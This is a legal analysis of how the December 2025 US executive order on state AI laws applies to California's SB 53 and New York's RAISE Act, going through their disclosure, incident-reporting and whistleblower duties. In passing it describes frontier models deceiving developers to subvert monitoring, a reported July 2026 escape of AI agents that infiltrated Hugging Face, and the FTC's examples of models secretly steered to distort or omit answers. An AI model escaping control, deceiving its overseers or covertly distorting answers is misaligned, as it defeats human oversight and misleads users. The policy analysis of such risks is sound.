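# The December 2025 executive order's categories of onerous state AI laws, applied to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

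## What the executive order says and how its two categories are worded

US President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", on 11 December 2025. Its instructions to federal agencies are meant to restrain state regulation of artificial intelligence until Congress passes a national standard. Section 4 requires the Secretary of Commerce to publish an evaluation of existing state AI laws (the Commerce evaluation) that identifies the "onerous" ones, which must include two categories. The truthful-outputs category covers laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs. The compelled-disclosure category covers laws that may force AI companies to disclose or report information in a way that violates the Constitution.

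California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, eight days after Trump signed the order. Both laws require developers of the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, to publish safety documents and report serious incidents to state officials. Whether the Commerce evaluation should cover either law depends first on one fifty-word sentence in section 4 of the order, and the drafters defined none of its terms.

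### Why Trump used an executive order

Preemption is the principle that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state law by passing a statute or by authorizing an agency to write rules that do so. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025), written for the research group LawAI, explains that a president generally cannot preempt state law alone. Trump did not claim to do so. Three days before the signing, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, wrote on X that an executive order could not preempt the states, though Congress could in theory, in a post quoted in LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*.

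Congress twice declined to block state AI laws before the executive order was issued. In mid-2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing those laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). Supporters then sought to put the moratorium in the annual defence bill. Hendrix (2025) reported in *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* that the administration circulated a six-page draft order on 19 November, while House Republicans were still considering that option. Congress left the moratorium out of the defence bill too, and according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026), the administration stopped waiting for legislators because of that refusal.

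Trump gives his reasons in section 1 of the order (Federal Register, 2025). He complains that fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, that states increasingly make companies build ideological bias into models, and that some state laws reach beyond state borders and burden interstate commerce. A White House fact sheet issued the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), counts over 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures and objects to a "patchwork of rules, disclosures, and reporting requirements".

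### What section 4 asks of Commerce

Section 4 begins with a general instruction for the Secretary of Commerce to identify "onerous laws that conflict with the policy set forth in section 2", and any laws that Commerce should refer to the AI Litigation Task Force. The task force is a Justice Department unit whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The one-sentence policy in section 2 is that the United States is to keep its "global AI dominance through a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". Almost any state law that costs a developer money could be read as conflicting with that policy.

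The fifty-word sentence comes next. The evaluation must, "at a minimum", identify

- laws that "require AI models to alter their truthful outputs", and
- laws that "may compel AI developers or deployers to disclose or report information", where the manner of doing so "would violate the First Amendment or any other provision of the Constitution".

"At a minimum" means that Commerce must list the laws in these two categories and may also list other laws that it finds onerous and in conflict with section 2. Some published summaries miss this. Alston & Bird's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Aiming to Curb State AI Regulation* (2025) says that laws "will be deemed onerous if" they fit one of the two descriptions, which treats the categories as a definition, although the same advisory later correctly notes that the order does not define "onerous". Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape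 and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State* (2026) is closer to the text, describing an evaluation of onerous laws, "particularly" those of the named kinds. If SB 53 fits neither category, Commerce does not have to list it but could still do so under the general instruction.

The November draft, which a forum user transcribed as *Rumored Trump EO*, used the word "onerous" only in the heading of section 4, and the text underneath covered any law that conflicted with the order's policy. The final version uses the word in the operative text, both in section 4 and in the funding provision that depends on it. As worded, the general instruction no longer covers a law that conflicts with federal policy but imposes little burden. A state could therefore argue that its law isn't onerous, though the Secretary still decides what counts as a burden.

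Commerce's evaluation must cover "existing" laws, which most naturally means laws that exist when Commerce publishes it. On that reading, the word would not exclude the RAISE Act just because it was not yet law on 11 December 2025.

### "Truthful outputs"

The executive order does not explain what makes an output truthful. Truthfulness is fairly easy to judge for a model's answer about the boiling point of water, but harder for a ranking of job applicants, a forecast or a refusal to answer, which are the outputs that state legislators tend to worry about. The word "alter" is also unclear. A law can alter an output only relative to what the model would otherwise have produced, and because developers shape a model's outputs throughout training, there is no obvious unaltered version to compare with.

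On a narrow reading, a law fits the category only if a developer cannot obey it without making a model produce something false. A broad reading would cover any law that leads developers to change accurate outputs, whether the change makes them false, incomplete or merely different.

The order's only example of a state law is Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, a ban on "algorithmic discrimination" that, according to section 1, "may even force AI models to produce false results". Section 7, on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has nearly the same phrase about truthful outputs and ties it to the federal ban on deceiving consumers. The White House fact sheet links the order to an earlier one, from July 2025, against ideological bias in the AI models that the government uses, and Hendrix had noticed the same connection in the draft. This is decent evidence that the administration had in mind laws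 about bias and discrimination in what models produce, and saw falsehood as the harm, but it does not bind Commerce to the narrow reading.

The category covers laws that "require" the alteration, not laws that might require it. Trump complains only that Colorado's law "may even force" false results, so on a strict reading the category does not clearly cover even the order's own example.

### "May compel" and "would violate"

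Compelled speech is speech that the law requires a person or company to make. The First Amendment also protects the choice to stay silent, so a duty to publish a document can raise a constitutional problem even when the document is accurate. Many such duties are lawful, such as the requirement that food companies print ingredient lists, and courts apply stricter or more lenient tests depending on the kind of speech. Alston & Bird suggested that the administration had in mind a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, against part of that state's Age-Appropriate Design Code. The code required online services that children were likely to use to write impact assessments and give them to regulators on request, and the court treated the assessments as compelled speech.

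That case helps interpret the phrase "disclose or report". The category covers both documents that a company publishes and filings that only officials see. It applies to "developers or deployers", so it covers businesses that use an AI system as well as those that build one.

The pairing of "may" with "would" is harder to interpret. "May compel" requires only a possibility, so the Secretary can list a law without settling what it will demand. For example, a duty to report an incident compels nothing until an incident happens, and whether a vague statute demands a given document may depend on how a state official reads it. "Would violate" requires a legal conclusion about the disclosure itself, so doubt about whether the demand is constitutional should be an obstacle to listing the law.

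Two law firms have paraphrased the order's disclosure category inaccurately, one making it broader and the other narrower. Baker Botts (2026) described it as laws that compel disclosures that "may violate the First Amendment", which moves the "may" from the compulsion to the violation and so includes any law with an arguable constitutional defect. Alston & Bird dropped the "may" and wrote of laws that require disclosure in a manner that "violates" the Constitution, which is a harder standard to meet than the order's. The Baker Botts version is the one worth checking for in other people's classifications, because a competent lawyer could write a complaint alleging that nearly any disclosure law violates the First Amendment.

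It is also a little odd that Section 4 assigns the legal conclusion to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary must consult four White House advisers, including the President's Counsel, but not the Attorney General. Commerce's conclusion about the First Amendment would be an executive department's opinion, and a judge would decide the question afresh.

The phrase "any other provision of the Constitution" extends the grounds of objection beyond speech. Those grounds can include Trump's complaint about state laws that burden interstate commerce, or a claim that forced disclosure takes a company's trade secrets without compensation. The category still covers only laws that compel disclosure or reporting, so a state law that bans a product without requiring either falls outside it, even if the ban is unconstitutional.

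### SB 53 in the draft and in the final order

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act appears in the order. SB 53 did appear in the November draft, though not by number: section 1 attacked California for "a complex and burdensome disclosure and reporting law" that rested on speculation about catastrophic risk. The White House cut that passage before the signing. It kept the fifty-word sentence of section 4 exactly as it was. (The forum transcription came out of ChatGPT with only a quick check by the person who posted it, but the phrases that Hendrix quoted from the draft match.)

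The compelled-disclosure category was in the same document as a complaint about California's "disclosure and reporting law", and it uses the same two terms, "disclose or report". This is fairly good evidence that the drafters had SB 53 in mind. The meaning of the deletion is less certain. Bullock took it as a sign of some softening and lowered his estimate that the administration would target SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable". Alston & Bird and Baker Botts both still named SB 53 and the RAISE Act as possible targets after the signing. The fact sheet criticizes California for considering rules that would make companies "censor outputs", a complaint unrelated to safety reports.

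### The sequence of agency steps

Several other steps in the order draw on the Commerce evaluation.

| Step | Section | Who acts | Deadline | Link to the Commerce evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | 3 | Attorney General | 30 days (10 January 2026) | May sue over laws in the evaluation "if appropriate" |
| Commerce evaluation | 4 | Secretary of Commerce | 90 days (11 March 2026) | |
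| Broadband funding notice | 5(a) | Commerce Department | 90 days (11 March 2026) | Cuts off states with onerous laws in the evaluation |
| Review of discretionary grants | 5(b) | All agencies | None | Covers laws in the evaluation, among others |
| Proceeding on a federal reporting standard | 6 | Chair of the Federal Communications Commission | 90 days after the evaluation | The evaluation starts the clock |
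| Policy statement on deceptive outputs | 7 | Chair of the FTC | 90 days (11 March 2026) | None |
| Proposal for a federal statute | 8 | Two White House advisers | None | None |

The money in section 5(a) comes from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme, a $42 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to bring high-speed internet to places without it. The notice would bar listed states from "non-deployment" funds, the part left over for purposes other than building networks, which Baker Botts put at about $21 billion. The bar applies only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Bullock judged section 5 the provision most likely to affect what states do, because a legislature may drop a bill to avoid a funding dispute, even if it would win that dispute in court years later.

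Section 6 may matter as much for SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Under it, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) is to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Bullock thought the laws in question were probably these two. He also doubted that the FCC has any such power, because its authority comes from a statute on telecommunications services, and AI is not one.

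The order lets the Task Force challenge any state AI law at odds with section 2, on any ground the Attorney General finds sound, without waiting for Commerce. Baker Botts described a stricter sequence, in which Commerce identifies laws first and the Justice Department sues afterwards. In a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026), Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom noted that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against Colorado's act in April 2026, and that two months later Commerce had still published neither its evaluation nor the funding notice. Jung added that the delay had left the FCC "in limbo", since its ninety days run from a document that had not yet been published.

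### What a listing does to a state law

Listing a state law in the Commerce report does not change its legal force, so California could still enforce SB 53 if Commerce named it. The order "does not have the force of law", according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Tries to Thwart Onerous AI State Regulation* (2025), and needs further agency action to have any effect. Alston & Bird wrote that the Commerce report "has no effect on its own", and Gibson Dunn's *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* advised businesses to plan on continued compliance with state AI laws. Under section 9, the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer facing a state penalty cannot rely on it as a defence.

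Enforcement stops only if a court blocks the law, Congress preempts it, an agency issues a preemptive rule that Congress authorized it to make, or the state agrees not to enforce it. Under Section 5(b), a state with a disfavoured law could keep a federal grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while the grant runs. A listing could therefore lead a state to stop enforcing a law without a court having ruled on it.

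### The exceptions in section 8

Under section 8, two White House advisers are to draft a proposal for a federal statute that would preempt state AI laws. Section 8(b) requires the proposal to exempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on computing and data centre infrastructure (except general permitting reforms), on state governments' own purchase and use of AI, and on unspecified "other topics". The November draft had no exceptions.

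These exceptions, in section 8(b), limit only "the legislative recommendation called for in subsection (a)". Sections 3 to 7 neither refer to them nor contain exceptions of their own, so Commerce could list a child safety law and the Task Force could sue over it. Section 1 does mention protecting children, but as something that a future national framework should do. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) describes child safety protections as "explicitly carved out from federal preemption efforts", as if the exceptions covered the whole order, which the text does not support.

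Alston & Bird took the exceptions in section 8(b) as a hint that laws on those topics may not be targets. Bullock reported that some right-leaning commentators expected agencies to leave child safety laws alone whether or not the order required it. He was not fully persuaded, because the category is broad and a state could recast many of the laws the White House dislikes as child safety measures. The exceptions matter little for SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because section 8(b) does not list catastrophic risk from frontier models. Even if Commerce chose to honour the exceptions in its evaluation, neither law would benefit unless officials added frontier safety under "other topics".

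## What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require, duty by duty

Commerce will list whole laws, but each act contains about a dozen separate duties. A court could find one duty unconstitutional and leave the others in force, because both acts have severability clauses. A classification therefore has to start with each duty and its statutory wording.

The California duties come from *Senate Bill No. 53*, which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on 29 September 2025. The rules on safety documents and incident reports are in §§ 22757.10 to 22757.16 of the Business and Professions Code, and the whistleblower rules are in §§ 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code. The bill also plans a public computing cluster, but that part places no duty on developers.

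### Which version of the RAISE Act applies

Governor Kathy Hochul signed two versions of New York's RAISE Act. When she signed the original bill in December 2025, she complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced a deal with legislators to change it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the resulting bill, the New York Legislature's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), on 27 March 2026. It repeals the original article of the General Business Law (Article 44-B) and replaces it with new §§ 1420 to 1429, many of them copied almost word for word from SB 53.

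The amending act also moved the RAISE Act's effective date to 1 January 2027. As of early December 2026, the Act is therefore enacted but not yet in force, according to a note on the official code page (New York Legislature, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026).

The old and new articles share section numbers, so it is easy to quote the superseded text by mistake. For example, Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use* reproduces the superseded § 1421, which required a developer to implement a "written safety and security protocol" before deploying a model. The current § 1421 requires a frontier AI framework instead.

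### Which models and companies the acts cover

The main definitions are the same in both acts (§ 22757.11 in California, § 1420 in New York).

- A **frontier model** is a foundation model whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that learned from a broad data set and can adapt to many tasks. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.
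- A **frontier developer** is a person or company that has trained such a model, or has started to, using or intending to use that much computing power.
- A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.
- A **catastrophic risk** is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

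The incident must also involve a model that gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. Both acts exclude risks from information publicly available elsewhere in similar form, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. Bias, defamation and consumer fraud are outside the definition unless they lead to one of these incidents at that scale.

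Both acts regulate developers, so a business that only uses a frontier model has no duties under them. A company that lightly fine-tunes another firm's frontier model is probably not covered either, because the definition of a frontier developer is based on the computing power the company itself used.

The RAISE Act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York (§ 1425). SB 53 has no equivalent territorial clause. The RAISE Act also exempts the Empire AI research consortium and academic research at accredited colleges in the state (§ 1426).

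### The frontier AI framework

A large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it (§ 22757.12(a); § 1421(1)). The framework has to cover ten topics:

- how the developer uses national, international and industry standards
- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk
- the mitigations it applies
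- how it reviews risks and mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company
- its use of outside assessors
- when and how it updates the framework
- how it secures the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour)
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- its internal governance
- how it manages catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

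Neither legislature set a threshold, chose a mitigation or fixed an acceptable level of risk. As the laws are written, a developer could satisfy the publication duty with a framework that describes modest precautions, provided it covers all ten topics. New York's content requirement is slightly stricter. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while a California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" it.

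Both acts require a developer to comply with its own framework. A developer that doesn't is liable for a civil penalty, even if the commitment it broke went beyond what the act requires. It can change the framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. It must also review the framework at least once a year.

The California Legislature found that the major developers already published such frameworks, but that not all reported consistently or in enough detail. New York's legislators adopted nearly the same finding. For companies that already had frameworks, the laws mainly add a list of required topics and a penalty for breaking a commitment.

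### Transparency reports

The transparency report has two layers, which differ in what they contain and who must publish them. Every frontier developer must publish the basic layer before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model (§ 22757.12(c)(1); § 1421(3)(a)). This layer contains seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the types of output it can produce, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

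Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework (§ 22757.12(c)(2); § 1421(3)(b)). Developers carry out these assessments by their own methods, and they do not have to publish the underlying tests or conclude that their models are dangerous.

A company can put all this in a larger document such as a system card, the technical report that developers commonly release with a new model. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so a company does not have to publish a report for a model it uses only internally.

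Neither act requires an outside audit. A developer must describe its approach to outside assessors in its framework and report how much they were involved, which may be not at all. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Newsom signed separate laws on independent organizations that assess AI models and on a state registry of AI auditors. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), from the same month, also lists the legislation on independent reviewers separately from SB 53.

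### Confidential summaries on internal use

Companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them. Every three months by default, a large frontier developer must send officials a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from this internal use (§ 22757.12(d); § 1422(2)). California's summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, and New York's go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers.

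SB 53 lets the developer specify another reasonable schedule by telling the agency in writing. The developer can also request one under the RAISE Act, but the office has to agree.

Both states exempt these summaries from public-records laws and require officials to limit access to them. New York's exemption, § 1422(6), appears to cite the wrong section. It refers to reports on internal use "pursuant to" § 1421, but the duty to send them is in § 1422. A court would probably apply the exemption anyway, because § 1421 requires no such report and the clause would otherwise cover nothing.

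Although the summaries are confidential, New York's office may share them with other government bodies at its discretion. California's act expressly authorizes officials to share incident and whistleblower reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but that provision does not mention the internal-use summaries.

### Critical safety incidents

Every frontier developer, large or not, must report critical safety incidents. The definition (§ 22757.11(d); § 1420(4)) covers four kinds of event:

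- unauthorized access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

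Only the deception category does not require actual harm, and it excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke the deception. The definition of a reportable incident therefore leaves out many events that engineers would call serious. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents broke out of an internal testing environment and infiltrated the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). When nobody is hurt and no catastrophic risk materializes, such an escape is reportable only if the agents deceived their developer in the way the definition describes.

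California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it (§ 22757.13(c)). New York gives them 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has (§ 1422(3)). A New York developer therefore cannot gain time by delaying its formal conclusion, and it may have to report early in its investigation. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both acts require notice within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police.

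Each state must set up a mechanism for reporting an incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Incident reports are exempt from public-records laws. Officials will publish or transmit only anonymized and aggregated information about them in annual reports, which start in 2027 in California and in 2028 in New York.

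Both acts also let state officials designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are equivalent or stricter, and a developer may then comply with it instead of the state's reporting rules. In New York, a developer that does so must still send the state copies of its federal reports. The option covers only incident reporting, so it would not excuse a developer from publishing a framework under either act.

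### False statements and redactions

No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk (§ 22757.12(e); § 1421(4)). Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. The ban extends beyond the required documents, so it could apply to an executive's remark in an interview. It covers the developer's own statements and does not regulate how a model answers users.

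Developers may redact their published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law (§ 22757.12(f); § 1421(5)). They must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. The right to redact covers only published documents. Confidentiality protects filings with officials, but the protection is weaker in New York. California's officials must "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before they pass incident reports on, while New York's office "may consider" them.

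### Whistleblower protection in California

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents (Labor Code § 1107.1). A frontier developer may not use a contract or policy to stop them from telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act, and it may not retaliate against them for doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals such a danger or violation.

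The developer must notify these employees of their rights. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and brief its officers and directors every quarter, except those accused in the report.

Employees can seek an injunction, and a court may award attorney's fees to those who win. Once an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to the employer's action, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

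### New York's disclosure statement

Under § 1428 of the RAISE Act, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. SB 53 has no comparable requirement.

The statement must give the company's names and addresses, three contact people and its owners. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more, or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer must list only owners of 50 per cent or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if the ownership of the model or other reported information changes. The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details, but nothing in the article bars it from publishing the ownership information.

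Registration has begun. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers must register by 1 January 2027 and that the Department of Financial Services calls the new office the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT).

DIGIT can also add to the duties in the statute. Section 1429 lets it write rules to implement the act and "consider additional reporting or publication requirements", such as providing information after an incident or sending frameworks directly to the office. A classification of the RAISE Act based only on the statute could go out of date as soon as DIGIT adopts a rule. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services a narrower rulemaking power, to designate federal substitutes for incident reporting.

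### Penalties

| | SB 53 (§ 22757.15) | RAISE Act (§§ 1427–1428) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can seek it | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Failure to file a disclosure statement, or to correct a false one | No such duty | $1,000 a day, imposed by DIGIT after a hearing |

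In both states, the attorney general can seek these penalties only from large frontier developers, for missing or deficient documents, unreported incidents, prohibited statements and breaches of their own frameworks. Smaller frontier developers must still publish the basic transparency report and report incidents, but neither act sets a civil penalty for failing to do so. The RAISE Act expressly creates no private right to sue. In November 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a new unit that will lead enforcement, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

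### The deployment ban that New York dropped

New York's original act barred developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to a summary on the website Granted AI. The summary lists penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models.

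The amending act repealed the whole article that contained the ban, and no section of the replacement forbids deployment because a model is too dangerous. Section 1428 can keep a model out of New York, but only because its developer has not filed a statement or paid its share. If a developer promises in its framework not to release a model that crosses some threshold, releasing the model anyway would violate § 1421, though the developer can revise the promise.

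State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the amending act, and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a much stronger bill, the "RAISE Act 2.0", at the end of October 2026. According to StateScoop, the bill would let DIGIT limit the computing power that developers use, let the attorney general ask a court to restrict a model's deployment in New York, and have state-licensed examiners check companies' risk assessments. These provisions are only proposed, so they do not belong in a classification of the current law.

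### Table of duties

The table separates the features of each duty that matter to the order's two categories. "Fact" means something an outsider could in principle check, such as a release date. "Own policy" means what the developer has decided to do, and "judgement about risk" means its assessment of the harm a model might cause. The state "supplies the categories" if the statute sets the headings or definitions the developer must use to describe itself. Each duty appears in both acts and applies to all frontier developers unless the first column limits it.

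| Duty | Who receives the information | Fact, own policy or judgement about risk | Does the state supply the categories? | Does it touch model outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework (large developers; § 22757.12(a), § 1421(1)) | Public | Own policy | Partly: ten topics and the definition of catastrophic risk | No |
| Follow the framework (large developers; same provisions) | Nobody | Not a disclosure | No | Indirectly, if the developer commits to limit what a model will answer |
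| Publish and justify changes to the framework (large developers; § 22757.12(b), § 1421(2)) | Public | Own policy | No | No |
| Publish a basic transparency report (§ 22757.12(c)(1), § 1421(3)(a)) | Public | Fact; own policy on uses and restrictions | Yes: seven items | No |
| Add summaries of risk assessments (large developers; § 22757.12(c)(2), § 1421(3)(b)) | Public | Judgement about risk; facts about evaluators and steps taken | Partly: four items and the definition of catastrophic risk | No |
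| Send summaries on internal use (large developers; § 22757.12(d), § 1422(2)) | Officials | Judgement about risk | Partly: the definition of catastrophic risk | No |
| Report critical safety incidents (§ 22757.13(c)(1), § 1422(3)(a)) | Officials | Fact; judgement on whether the event qualifies | Yes: four kinds of incident | No |
| Give 24-hour notice of imminent danger (§ 22757.13(c)(2), § 1422(3)(b)) | Officials | Fact; judgement on whether danger is imminent | Yes | No |
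| Make no materially false or misleading statements (§ 22757.12(e), § 1421(4)) | Nobody: it restricts statements to any audience | Can apply to all three | Partly: the definition of catastrophic risk | No |
| Explain redactions (§ 22757.12(f), § 1421(5)) | Public | Fact and the developer's reasons | Yes: five permitted grounds | No |
| Do not silence or punish whistleblowers (SB 53 only; Labor Code § 1107.1(a)–(b)) | Nobody | Not a disclosure | Not applicable | No |
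| Notify employees of their rights (SB 53 only; § 1107.1(d)) | Employees | Fact | Yes | No |
| Run an anonymous reporting channel (large developers, SB 53 only; § 1107.1(e)) | The employee who reported; officers and directors | Fact: the report and the company's response | Partly | No |
| File a disclosure statement (large developers, RAISE Act only; § 1428(1)–(3)) | Officials, who publish a list of filers | Fact | Yes | No |
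| Pay a share of DIGIT's costs (large developers, RAISE Act only; § 1428(4)) | Nobody | Not a disclosure | Not applicable | No |

Some of the mixed entries are open to argument because the same incident form can call for either a fact, such as whether a person died, or a judgement, such as whether a model's deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The "partly" entries reflect that the legislature decided which harms count as catastrophic, while the developer decides how to test for them and what the results mean.

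## Do the laws require models to alter truthful outputs?

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act sets rules for what a model may tell its users, so on an ordinary reading neither law belongs in the truthful-outputs category. Critics' best argument rests on the duty to follow a published framework, which can include promises about what a model will refuse to answer.

The order does not define the category, so the best evidence of what federal officials mean by it is their treatment of Colorado's AI Act. The Justice Department has challenged that law in court, and the FTC has criticized it in a proposed policy statement.

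### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's SB 24-205 covered AI systems that help decide who gets a mortgage, a university place or a job. Companies that built or used those systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". The term included both deliberate bias and unlawful disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral disadvantages people of one race, sex or other protected group.

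In the order, Trump complains that a developer might have to make a model's results false to avoid a disparate impact. A credit model, for example, predicts how likely each applicant is to repay a loan. If its predictions are accurate and one group scores lower on average, raising that group's scores to close the gap would make them less accurate. But if the model underestimates the group because of flawed training data, the same adjustment would make it more accurate. The National Consumer Law Center's statement *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the idea that any attempt to remove bias makes a system less accurate. Nobody can tell from the statute alone whether Colorado's law forced false results, because that depends on the model.

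xAI, the company that develops the Grok chatbot, sued over the act on 9 April 2026. On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) moved to intervene on xAI's side. It relied on the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which limits discrimination by states. The department alleges that Colorado makes companies prevent unintentional disparate impact based on characteristics such as race and sex, while exempting some discrimination designed to advance "diversity".

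Brett Shumate, who heads the department's Civil Division, also complained in the announcement about laws that "force AI models to produce false results". But a court could accept the equal protection claim without deciding whether any output was true, so a federal victory might leave the truthful-outputs category unaddressed.

On 27 April the federal district court in Colorado ordered the state's attorney general not to enforce the act, or any legislation amending it, until the state finished writing its rules and the court ruled on the constitutional challenge, according to the trade news site PPC Land (2026).

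Colorado's legislators then replaced the act with SB 26-189, which dates from 14 May 2026, according to Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and contains disclosure rules and consumer rights for automated decisions. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. As of July, PPC Land had reported no ruling on the constitutional challenge. Because the legislature has repealed the original act, the court may never rule on the provisions that Trump complained about.

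### The FTC's theory of deception

On 1 July, nearly four months after the deadline in section 7 of the order, the FTC (2026) released its proposed policy statement by a 2–0 vote. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the reasoning, which has five steps:

1. AI companies have told consumers, explicitly or by implication, that their systems try to give the best answer the technology allows. The FTC cites marketing by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.
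2. Consumers therefore expect accurate answers that serve their own goals. The FTC adds that they accept answers without checking them more than 90 per cent of the time.
3. A company that steers its system towards some other goal, which users did not request and would not expect, is likely to mislead them about something that matters to their decisions. That is deception under the FTC Act.
4. The company's motive is irrelevant, so compliance with a state law is no defence.
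5. A state law that requires a company to deceive its customers conflicts with the FTC Act, and the federal act preempts it to the extent of the conflict.

A company can avoid the problem by telling users what its system prioritizes. The FTC would not accept a disclosure buried in the terms of service, and it expects a more prominent disclosure the further the system departs from what users assume.

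The FTC's examples of distortion include omissions as well as false statements. In one, a developer secretly trains its model to correct "historical injustices" in its factual answers, which would make some of those answers false. In another, a model avoids politically sensitive topics without telling users, though it might never produce a false sentence. The second example gives some official support to the broad reading of the category, under which a law can alter a truthful output by making it incomplete.

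The FTC does not treat hallucinations, the false answers that a model gives because of technical limits, as deceptive in themselves, although a company may deceive people about how often they happen. It also accepts systems that balance accuracy against goals such as brevity and clarity, or that write fiction when users ask for it. Spencer Fane reports that blocking illegal content and preventing cyberattacks also raise no issue for the FTC. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026, footnote 40) describes that exemption slightly differently, as covering limits for cybersecurity and refusals to produce "unprotected" content. The difference matters for biological information, because accurate scientific information can be dangerous and still have First Amendment protection.

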